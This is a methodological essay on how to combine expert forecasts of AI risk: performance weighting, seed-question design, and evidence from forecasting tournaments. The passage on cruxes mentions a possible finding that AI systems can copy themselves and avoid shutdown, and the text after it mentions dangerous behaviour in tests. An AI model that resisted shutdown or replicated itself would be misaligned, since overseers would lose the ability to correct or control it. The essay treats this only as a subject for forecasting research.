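Equal weighting could be as good as performance weighting even if the differences between experts are real, because those differences could be too small, or too hard to measure with ten seed questions, for the weights to help. Cooke and colleagues argue that equal weighting can be as good only if the differences are noise, but their argument doesn't rule out these possibilities.

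Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, typically of size 1 for the better forecaster and 1.2 for the other. The best possible weights are 59% and 41%, which give an average squared error 3% lower than equal weights do. If a small sample leads to weights of 80% and 20%, the squared error is 14% higher than with equal weights. Such errors in estimating the weights are one reason economists have found simple averages of forecasts so hard to beat. Weighting by performance has more to gain when forecasters differ greatly in accuracy, and the accuracy scores suggest that they often do.

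Small sets of seeds make large errors in the weights quite likely. Cooke calculates that an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time has a 24% chance of getting a better accuracy score than a perfectly calibrated expert on five seeds, and a 14% chance on ten. Milder overconfidence, with ranges that contain the truth 80% of the time, is much harder to detect, and even 50 seeds aren't enough to detect it reliably.

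### Objections to the method

Bolger and Rowe made a different objection in 2015, which Rae and Alexander (2017) summarise in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*. They argued that seeds mostly test skill at expressing uncertainty. A well-calibrated person who knows little about the subject could outscore an overconfident specialist, and they saw no reason to expect the higher scorer to do better on the target questions. Cooke replied that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there was no reason to doubt that good calibration on the seeds would carry over.

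Each side puts the burden of proof on the other. The held-back tests partly support Cooke, because they show that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. But seed questions, unlike target questions, have answers that somebody could find out fairly soon. An expert on AI could be well calibrated about next year's reported fraud losses and still be badly wrong about a pandemic in 2031.

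Rae and Alexander see the length of this dispute as a sign that persuasive evidence about experts' risk estimates is hard to get. They accept that combining several experts improves judgement, but find no evidence that complicated processing, such as fuzzy algorithms or neural networks, works better than simple methods. The Classical Model is simpler than those examples and has been tested far more, so their conclusion is only weak evidence against it.

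Another concern is that the method's developers have done most of the validation. Cooke helped write both later large studies, and Mazzuchi, who worked on the 62-study test, helped write one of them. The trouble with Lin and Cheng's figures shows that they have good reason to check other people's code, but their own team also chose which score to use and how to split the seeds. The data are public, so outsiders can repeat the tests with a different score or split.

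In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), whose group usually uses equal weights, applied the Classical Model to 58 people in eight groups who had answered 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Again, optimised performance weights improved informativeness but not accuracy. The typical group's informativeness rose from 1.14 with equal weights to about 1.6, while its accuracy score was 0.36 with both. In some groups, though, the optimised pool's best estimates were further from the truth than those of the middle-ranked member.

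These comparisons were all in-sample, so they probably make performance weighting look better than it is. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weighting can improve a pooled estimate, but that this can't be guaranteed in advance. They leave decision-makers to judge whether it is worth the extra work.

### What forecasting tournaments add

Forecasting tournaments provide separate evidence for using track records. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won a five-year tournament on current events run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The project selected a small group of superforecasters from more than 3,000 participants based on past accuracy. Colson and Cooke describe this as giving 98% of participants zero weight, and see the project's success as support for performance weighting.

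The comparison is useful but loose. Two per cent of 3,000 is about 60 people, so the project could be very selective and still average many opinions. By contrast, global weighting put all the weight on one expert in 15 of the 33 Classical Model studies. The tournament also asked members of the public about current events, while the Classical Model asks specialists about technical quantities.

In other tournaments, a pool has done well without weighting forecasters by their track records. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts by giving more weight to recent ones. This community forecast does extremely well in the site's own tournaments, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a survey report by political scientists who monitor US democracy. An AI risk panel as large as the Delphi survey's 272 experts could combine both approaches by dropping its worst scorers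 and averaging the rest.

### Correcting the pool instead of the weights

Weighting can't remove an error that the whole panel shares. If three experts give chances of 40%, 50% and 60% to a type of event that happens 20% of the time, every weighted average of their answers will be between 40% and 60%. The alternative is to recalibrate the pool, which means combining the experts' answers and then adjusting the result according to how similar forecasts turned out.

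Bright Line Watch does this for political scientists' forecasts of events that would be bad for US democracy. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked 69 past events, with an average of 254 forecasts each. The experts gave these events an average chance of 45%, but only 22% of them happened. The experts were still good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50% happened, compared with 13 of the 16 above 75%.

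Little fitted a smooth curve that converts the median forecast into the share of such events that occurred. On this curve, a median of 70% for one event became 41%, and a median of 50% for another became 14%, while very high forecasts hardly changed. The average squared errors (Brier scores) were:

| Forecast | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
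| Median of all experts | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Someone who gave every event a 22% chance would also have scored 0.17, so the unadjusted median was no better than knowing the overall rate. The adjusted median was much better, but Little fitted the curve to the same 69 events used to measure the errors, so the improvement is probably overstated for the same reason as in the first tests of performance weighting.

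Recalibration and weighting can also work together. Political scientists who specialised in American politics were more accurate than their colleagues, as were those who had completed ten or more of the surveys. The experts with the lowest opinion of US democracy exaggerated the dangers most and did only slightly better than someone who said 50% every time. On an AI risk panel, general pessimism about AI might similarly raise an expert's estimates for every risk, but this would need to be checked.

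Recalibration needs a record of similar forecasts with known outcomes. In its July 2026 survey, Bright Line Watch adjusted 568 experts' forecasts of whether certain attacks on democracy would be attempted. It also asked how likely each attack would be to succeed if attempted. The group suspected those answers were too pessimistic as well, but left them unadjusted because it had no earlier forecasts of that kind to compare with outcomes. Organisers of an AI panel could build a record for yearly fraud losses or reported cyberattacks within a few years. They would have no such record for catastrophes, and a curve fitted to forecasts of common events might be badly wrong for an event with a chance of 1% or less.

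## How are seed questions about AI built?

Performance weighting depends on good seed questions, and nobody seems to have published a tested set for a broad AI risk panel. The rules for writing seed questions come mostly from other fields. Forecasting surveys about AI also provide some useful experience, because many of their questions now have answers.

### What a seed question needs

A seed question has to come from the experts' own field, and the experts must not know its answer. A named source has to publish the answer before the organisers set the weights. The question should also resemble the target questions as closely as possible.

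Exact wording prevents many later disputes about a question's answer. In March 2026, the Kent Clark Center (2026), which polls economists, asked what the US unemployment rate would be in December 2026. The question specified the measure (U3) and the official report that would contain it, due in January 2027.

The predictions in the State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review, are looser. One from the previous year was that opposition to data centres would sway certain US elections in 2026. It was graded "partial" because the opposition's effect on November's results was still unclear at publication. Another was that a Chinese lab would overtake the US-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. This counted as a hit because a Chinese model led one leaderboard for web development in July. Such predictions can start a good discussion, but a formula can only score them properly if the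 answer doesn't depend on who grades them.

Hanea and Nane advise against seed questions that only test memory. Experts can answer a question about a famous past fraud by remembering the news, but to estimate next year's fraud losses they have to combine several uncertain factors, as they would for a target question. Hanea and Nane recommend writing the seed questions with one or two specialists, who then can't sit on the panel, and testing the questions before the real exercise.

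They also want seeds to have exactly the same format as the targets, because skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. In two studies they cite, experts who gave better quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (Redondo, Ríos Insua and colleagues, 2019) departed from this rule when it applied the Classical Model to cybersecurity. It scored experts on ranges and medians for general quantities, then used the resulting weights to average single probabilities, such as the chance of a harmful attack on a company whose network showed no sign of infection. These seeds would not reveal an expert who was good at the first task but poor at the second.

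Seed questions that ask for counts work better when the answer is likely to be in the dozens or more. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who expects one of ten healthy coral reefs to become diseased. The only whole number below the expert's median of one is zero, but a 5% quantile of zero literally means a 5% chance that fewer than zero reefs become diseased. A question about how many AI-assisted attacks will close a hospital next quarter would have the same problem.

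### Past data or short-range forecasts?

Organisers can ask about past facts that the experts haven't seen, or about figures that will appear soon after the experts answer. Hanea and Nane prefer upcoming figures, ideally on exactly the same subject as the target questions. Their last resort is past data on a related subject.

With past data, nobody has to wait for the answers. Hanea and Nane suggest using confidential reports, such as records of salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces. For AI, a bank might share its unpublished losses from payment scams that used cloned voices, or an AI company might share how many accounts it closed for writing malware. Few organisations will want to share such figures, though, and if organisers use public data instead, experts might look up the answers.

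Redondo and colleagues used the number of new types of ransomware in the previous year as one of their seeds. An expert with a search engine might find that figure in a few minutes, and an AI assistant that can search the web would probably be faster. Someone who cheated by looking up ten answers, then set their medians just below five of them and just above the other five, would get a statistical accuracy score of 0.55 with extremely narrow ranges. They could easily end up with most of the weight.

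Hanea and Nane's solution is to have a facilitator sit with each expert, in person or on a video call, while they answer seed questions based on past data. This is manageable for a panel of 15 but would be a lot of work for one as large as the Delphi survey's.

Forecasts need no supervision because nobody can look up a figure that doesn't exist yet. Experts could still ask an AI model for its forecast, but that matters less if they may use the same model on the target questions, because the seeds then test the combination of expert and model that the organisers will rely on. The main drawback of forecasts is delay, since the organisers can't calculate any weights until the answers arrive. Forecasts also restrict the seeds to things that can change noticeably within a few months. They still seem the better default for AI, where so much information is public and searchable.

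### What earlier AI forecasts got wrong

At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which also produce forecasts and explanations of AI. These are the main numerical questions:

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
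|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
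| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were very close on two benchmarks and within 13 points on two more, but the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low and the revenue forecast was almost half the true figure. The forecasters came to the survey mainly through social media and a newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so an AI risk panel might do better or worse. Comparing the group's median with the outcome also doesn't test anyone's calibration. The survey is more useful as evidence about the questions.

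The revenue question gave an out-of-date baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is closer but still far too low, so the forecasters also underestimated growth. If organisers give a baseline, they should check it, because an error in it will push everyone's answers in the same direction.

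Another question, whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high, became impossible to score when OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Forecasters had put the chance at 40%. A company can change or drop its own safety categories at any time, so they are a poor basis for seeds. Official statistics are usually more stable.

The timing of the answers also affected how well people did, so a ranking that ignored the dates would partly reward people for replying late. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 275 of the 413 ranked forecasters answered after that announcement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works at the project, came 41st overall but eighth among the 138 who answered before it.

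The same thing happened to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the median expert's prediction that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Organisers can reduce this problem by collecting all seed answers within a few days and discarding any question on which major news breaks in the meantime.

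Some questions that look long-term resolve early. In August and September 2025, experts surveyed for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2030. A quarter of them put it at 10% or less, and another quarter put it at 50% or more. OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?".

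Benchmark scores can also jump for reasons that have little to do with an expert's understanding. The median expert in another LEAP survey expected the best 2026 score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the article that the test had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five. The 19-point error therefore amounts to about three problems.

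The AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran a similar survey for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps its users. It closed on 25 January 2026, and nobody can score it properly until the year is over.

### How many seeds are enough?

Cooke's 1991 book recommended eight to ten seeds, however many target questions there were. The 49 more recent studies that Nane and Cooke analysed each used between seven and 21 seeds, and 21 of the studies used ten. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 seeds if there are up to 35 target questions and the workshop lasts at least a full day. They say this recommendation comes from experience and not from research on how quickly experts get tired.

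Too few seeds make the weights unstable. When Colson and Cooke varied how many seeds they used to set the weights, performance weighting didn't consistently favour the more accurate experts until they used over 70% of the seeds, or about eight in a typical panel with ten. The weights also became much less volatile as they added seeds up to about that point, but only slightly less volatile after it. This is a reason to avoid very small sets, though it doesn't show how much a panel would gain from using 20 seeds instead of ten.

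The experts' time limits how many seed questions a survey can include. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP's account of its methods, reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on a survey. If each seed takes three minutes, 15 seeds would take 45 minutes, leaving no time for the target questions. A remote panel would therefore need either fewer seeds or two sessions.

Seed questions are harder to choose for a panel on many kinds of AI risk, because its members know about different things. A fraud specialist who does badly on questions about AI benchmarks may still be an excellent judge of fraud. Hanea and Nane suggest balancing the seeds across the fields involved or, if there is enough money, running separate panels with their own seeds. But 15 seeds for each of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains would mean writing 360 questions, so a few broad groups, such as crime, work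 and AI capabilities, are more realistic.

### When the answers share a cause

Twelve seeds amount to twelve separate tests only if their answers are independent. Suppose all twelve are about benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue. An expert who happens to guess the speed of AI progress correctly will do well on every one, despite being right about only one thing. Another expert might give fast progress a 10% chance, which could be reasonable. If progress then turns out to be fast, nearly every answer will land above that expert's median, and they will get a terrible score because of a single surprise.

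A formula from survey sampling converts *n* equally correlated questions into an effective number of independent ones:

*Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Here ρ is the correlation between surprises, where a surprise is how far the true answer falls above or below what the expert expected. With 12 seeds and a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 12 / 4.3, or about 2.8.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that the formula gives only the worst case for the Classical Model. Statistical accuracy depends on which of four bins each answer falls into, and sorting answers into bins removes some of the dependence between them. Calleo's more exact formula, which assumes that the surprises follow a joint bell curve, gives about 5.6 effective seeds in the same example, which is still fewer than half of the twelve.

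Adding more questions of the same kind helps only up to a point. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can be worth more than about 15 independent ones. More seeds can even do harm, because the standard score treats each one as independent evidence. Perfectly calibrated experts should score below 0.05 for accuracy about 5% of the time. In Calleo's simulations with the strongest dependence, they did so 14% of the time with ten seeds, 39% with 30 and 68% with 100.

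Real panels have this problem too. Calleo examined three, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil and economic growth. Each had 18 to 21 seeds, equivalent to only about 11 to 13 independent ones. Many seeds were the same quantity measured in different places. For example, eight of the 21 seeds on political violence were the numbers of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. The estimates are rough, since reasonable changes to the assumptions moved the equivalent number of independent seeds for the political violence panel between about 8 and 15.

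Calleo also developed corrected scores that allow for dependence. They removed most of the unfair low scores, but they didn't improve the weights. In simulations with eight experts and 20 seeds, Calleo compared the pools on 40 new questions. These are the errors under the strongest dependence, as a percentage of the error from equal weighting:

| Panel | Standard scores, no cut-off | Corrected scores, no cut-off | Standard scores, optimised cut-off |
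|---|---|---|---|
| Half the experts poorly calibrated | 83% | 86% | 96% |
| Most experts well calibrated | 81% | 83% | 95% |

The standard scores penalise every expert too heavily, but they still take the most weight away from those who are clearly worse. The corrected scores give those experts more weight because they treat the evidence against them as weaker. Optimising the cut-off put almost all the weight on one or two people and lost most of the benefit of weighting. The experts were simulated, so the percentages may not apply to real panels, but the last column adds to the case for keeping several experts in the pool.

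Correcting the scores afterwards doesn't improve the weights, so organisers should choose seeds with different causes. They can also record each seed's quantity, place and period, as Calleo recommends, so that someone can later estimate the dependence between seeds.

The 2025 survey suggests that AI questions don't all depend on one guess about how fast AI will progress. The median forecasts were too low for Cybench and revenue but too high for SWE-bench Verified and public concern. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Kokotajlo and a colleague, Thomas Larsen, did particularly well on Cybench and worst on RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress. However, nobody seems to have measured the correlation between these questions.

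Experts also tend to be surprised by the same questions. Nane and Cooke looked at where each true answer fell within each expert's distribution in the 2018 ice-sheet study. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in these positions, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. On one question, the truth was on average at the experts' 94th percentile, so nearly everyone had guessed too low. The experts could still differ in calibration, because someone who guesses too high as often as too low can still give ranges that are far too narrow. But if the experts' errors on a few such questions had a common cause, most of the panel would get low scores together.

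Dependence between seed questions also complicates the earlier evidence for performance weighting. Calleo points out that if researchers randomly split related seeds between setting the weights and testing them, the same unexpected outcomes affect both halves, so experts who were lucky in one half will tend to be lucky in the other. A fairer test would keep related questions in the same half.

### A draft set of seeds

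Suppose a panel answers in mid-December 2026 and the organisers want to set the weights in May 2027. Here is a fully worded seed that they could use:

> How much money will the FBI's complaint centre report that victims lost to investment fraud in 2026, counting only complaints that mention AI? The answer is the figure in the first published version of its annual report for 2026, due in April 2027. The figure for 2025 was $632 million. If the centre publishes no comparable figure by 15 May 2027, the organisers will drop the question.

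The experts would give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The figure covers only losses that victims report and connect with AI, so experts have to predict reporting habits as well as fraud. The seed question is therefore an imperfect stand-in for the target question about total losses, but the organisers will have a definite answer to it.

The full draft has twelve questions, shortened here:

| Subject | Question | Source of the answer | Verdict |
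|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by 31 March 2027 | METR | Keep |
| Capabilities | Best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 by 31 March 2027 | Epoch AI | Weak: saturated |
| Incidents | Crashes of self-driving cars in 2026, as reported by 31 March 2027 | US road-safety regulator | Keep |
| Incidents | Incidents added from January to March 2027 | AI Incident Database | Weak: depends on reporting |
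| Fraud losses | Losses in 2026 investment-fraud complaints that mention AI | FBI complaint centre | Keep |
| Fraud losses | Total fraud losses that consumers reported for 2026 | US Federal Trade Commission | Keep |
| Cyberattacks | Software flaws added from January to March 2027 to the official list of those that attackers have exploited | US cybersecurity agency (CISA) | Keep |
| Adoption | Share of businesses using AI, in the last results published in March 2027 | US Census Bureau | Keep |
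| Adoption | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 | News reports | Weak: no official figure |
| Employment | Change in jobs at computer systems design firms, December 2026 to March 2027 | US Bureau of Labor Statistics | Keep |
| Employment | US unemployment rate in December 2026 | US Bureau of Labor Statistics | Weak: nearly certain |
| Regulation | Proposed and final federal rules that mention "artificial intelligence", January to March 2027 | Federal Register | Keep |

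FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, would have been a good seed question a year earlier. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, but an OpenAI model reached 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!". Every expert would now answer with something between 97% and 100%, so the question would barely distinguish between them. The METR question has no such upper limit, but it needs to specify a particular set of tasks because METR has started to use new, harder ones.

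Entries in the AI Incident Database depend so heavily on reporting that an expert could understand AI incidents very well and still be unable to predict how many the editors will add. The crash count also depends on reporting rules, but those rules are legal requirements, and the organisers can state which version applies.

The revenue question produced the largest proportional underestimate in the 2025 survey, so it might separate experts well. But both companies' figures would have to come from news reports, which may disagree. Some experts may also confuse annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) with the total for the year. The question would become a good seed if the organisers could name one publication whose figures would count.

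The unemployment question is nearly the same as one the Kent Clark Center asked in March, when the answer was nine months away. By mid-December the November rate is public, and it rarely moves by more than one or two tenths of a point in a month. The change in jobs at computer systems design firms is harder to predict, and it is closer to the concern that AI will replace programmers.

Counting federal rules is a crude way to measure regulation, since a rule may mention AI only in passing. Questions could instead ask whether a particular measure will pass, but one answer is often much more likely than the other. In December 2025, forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave an 11% chance that the US government would introduce new export controls explicitly aimed at frontier AI development by the end of July 2026. If no such controls came, a forecast of 11% would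 get a Brier score of 0.012 and a forecast of 2% would get 0.0004, so it would take many questions like this to tell two such forecasters apart. Yes-or-no questions would also need a separate exercise.

Eight of the twelve seeds are worth keeping, and they have fairly different causes. The two fraud questions are the most closely related. If their correlation were 0.5 and the other seeds were independent, Calleo's formula would give an effective number of about 7.6. If every pair of the eight had a correlation of 0.3, it would be only about 4.6.

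Seven of the eight draft seed questions rely on figures from US government agencies, which would put experts from other countries at a disadvantage. Another government shutdown could also delay several answers at once, as the one in autumn 2025 delayed official jobs figures. The organisers would have to confirm that each agency still plans to publish its figure on time and in the same form. To reach the 15 seeds that Hanea and Nane recommend, they would need at least seven more, preferably from other countries and on subjects missing from the draft, such as privacy and discrimination.

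## Does accuracy on near-term questions carry over to catastrophic risks?

The draft seed questions would show who can forecast next spring's fraud figures, but the organisers would use the resulting weights on questions such as whether AI will help cause a pandemic by 2031. Performance weighting assumes that skill at the first kind of question carries over to the second. The held-back tests couldn't check this assumption because they used only seed questions.

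Accuracy on near-term questions may not carry over to catastrophic risks. Someone who knows the recent trend and how much it usually varies will do well on most near-term questions. An AI catastrophe would break the trend, and no expert has been able to forecast a series of them and learn from the results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on automated forecasting, notes in its review of earlier research that superforecasters' ability in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to others. Still, some habits, such as checking how often similar things have happened, should help with almost any question.

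### The 2022 tournament

The best evidence about AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive arguments. Some forecasts could be checked within three years, while others extended to 2100.

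The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*), while the median superforecaster gave 0.38% (cited by Lohn, 2026, in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*). The estimate therefore differs about eightfold depending on which group one trusts.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which summarises its September 2025 report. Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to four things that happened:

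| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes all depended on how fast language models improved, so they were not independent. If they had been, the experts' probabilities would have made the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' probabilities would, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If the four outcomes amounted to one surprise, the ratio would be only about 2.5.

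The superforecasters were closer than the experts on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, the experts expected $3.50, and it actually cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes a year, the experts expected 0.60 million, and the outcome was 0.01 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did on all of these questions, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on green technology.

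Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a statistically insignificant difference. But a comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions could be a poor test for catastrophic risk, because someone who always predicts the status quo will do well until a disaster happens.

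### What the near-zero correlations mean

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

This result shows only that the more accurate forecasters had no distinctive view of long-run risk. It doesn't show whether they were better at judging that risk, because the institute correlated accuracy with opinions about long-run risk, and nobody knows how accurate those opinions are. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 5%. Four good forecasters say 4%, 5%, 5% and 6%, and four poor ones say 0.1%, 1%, 9% and 9.9%. Both groups average 5%, so the correlation between skill and estimated risk is zero, even though the good forecasters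 are much closer to the truth. The correlation could also be zero if skill didn't carry over at all.

A strong correlation would also have been hard to interpret. If the more accurate forecasters had given lower estimates of extinction, that might have reflected better judgement, or just an expectation of slow change that happened to produce accurate answers to the short-run questions.

The finding does have a practical consequence for weighting. In a linear pool, the effect of the weights on a probability follows from a simple identity:

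*Weighted average = plain average + covariance of weights and estimates / average weight*

If the weights are unrelated to the estimates, the covariance is zero and the weighted average equals the plain one. In the example above, the pooled estimate is 5% with any weights that treat the members of each group alike. So performance weights based on the tournament's short-run questions would probably have changed its pooled risk estimates very little, provided they were spread over many people. Weights concentrated on one or two people could have moved the estimates a lot, up or down depending on who happened to score highest.

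The evidence for a zero correlation is also weak. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Noise in the accuracy scores also makes any real relationship look smaller. If, for illustration, 30% of the variation in those scores came from lasting differences in skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.16, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, so a test of skill on AI alone would be noisier still.

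The tournament also included few obviously bad forecasters, whose views might have differed more. The large gap between participants and the public suggests that short-run questions can at least identify people who are much worse than the rest. This is another reason to favour dropping the worst scorers over looking for a single best expert.

### Reasons to trust one side

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues for the superforecasters' lower figures on three other grounds. People with lower estimates of catastrophic risk were better at predicting what others would say, people with high estimates showed signs of a pessimistic bias, and the track-record evidence, which the paper calls scant, slightly favoured superforecasters. The September 2025 results further weaken the track-record evidence, because experts did about as well as superforecasters overall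 and better on the four AI outcomes.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk made forecasts that were particularly extreme over the long range but not the short range. They also overestimated other people's forecasts of long-range AI risk. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to be proved wrong.

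If that is right, seed questions won't reveal the bias, because it appears only on questions that nobody will score soon. But the same pattern could arise without bias. Two people can expect much the same from AI over the next three years and disagree in good faith about what happens once it is far more capable than humans. Seed questions that resolve within months can't show which explanation is correct.

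The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and should better test whether forecasting skill lasts over eight years, but it will still provide little evidence about extinction by 2100.

### Telling 0.1% from 1%

Even if skill does carry over, ordinary seeds hardly test one skill that catastrophic risks require, which is judging very small probabilities. Suppose one expert gives each of several unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance, and another gives each a 1% chance. Every disaster that fails to happen favours the first expert, but only by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Here is how slowly that evidence builds up:

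| Number of questions | Evidence for 0.1% over 1% if no disaster happens | Chance of at least one disaster if 1% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 to 1 | 10% |
| 38 | 1.4 to 1 | 32% |
| 100 | 2.5 to 1 | 63% |
| 300 | 15 to 1 | 95% |

A single disaster would shift the evidence about tenfold in the other direction. To have a good chance of telling these experts apart, an organiser therefore needs about 300 independent questions, which would take each expert 15 hours at three minutes a question.

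Organisers could ask experts to forecast rare events in many fields, such as bank failures, dam failures and sudden changes of government, and check how often the events each expert rates at 1% happen. This might expose people who say 1% when they mean "very unlikely". But the organisers would still have to assume that someone who estimates small probabilities well for bank failures also does so for AI risks.

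### Looking for earlier signs

If forecasts of a catastrophe can't be scored, earlier events might still show who is closer to the truth. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, with 11 "concerned" domain experts and 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

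The two groups disagreed widely both before and after their discussions. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Much of this movement had little to do with the discussions, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

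The participants looked for **cruxes**, events whose outcome would change their minds. One of the best cruxes that would resolve by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

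Such figures tend to be small for a mathematical reason. People with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction, because if they did, they should already have moved. Suppose one person puts the risk at 25% and another at 1%, and both give some warning sign a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, they will move to 45% and 3%, and if it doesn't, to 20% and 0.5%. The gap will be either 42 or 19.5 points, and its probability-weighted average is 24 points, the same as at the start. A crux can narrow the expected gap only if the two sides disagree about how likely the event is.

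A crux can still be useful to one person. At least half of each group had a question that was 5 to 10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. The institute illustrates this with someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of an earlier event at 20%. This person would lower their risk estimate to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't.

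Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities did not turn out to be strong cruxes. This complicates performance weighting, because many of the easiest seed questions to write are about those subjects. A panel could score its experts on METR's time horizons and on jobs at software firms without covering what they disagree about. Questions about dangerous behaviour in tests would be more relevant, although some will take years to resolve.

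Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics' median chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the skeptics in 2450. The skeptics also started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to species that had died out after more intelligent ones arrived.

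Similar stubbornness appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that among participating researchers who described whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

### Chains of conditional questions

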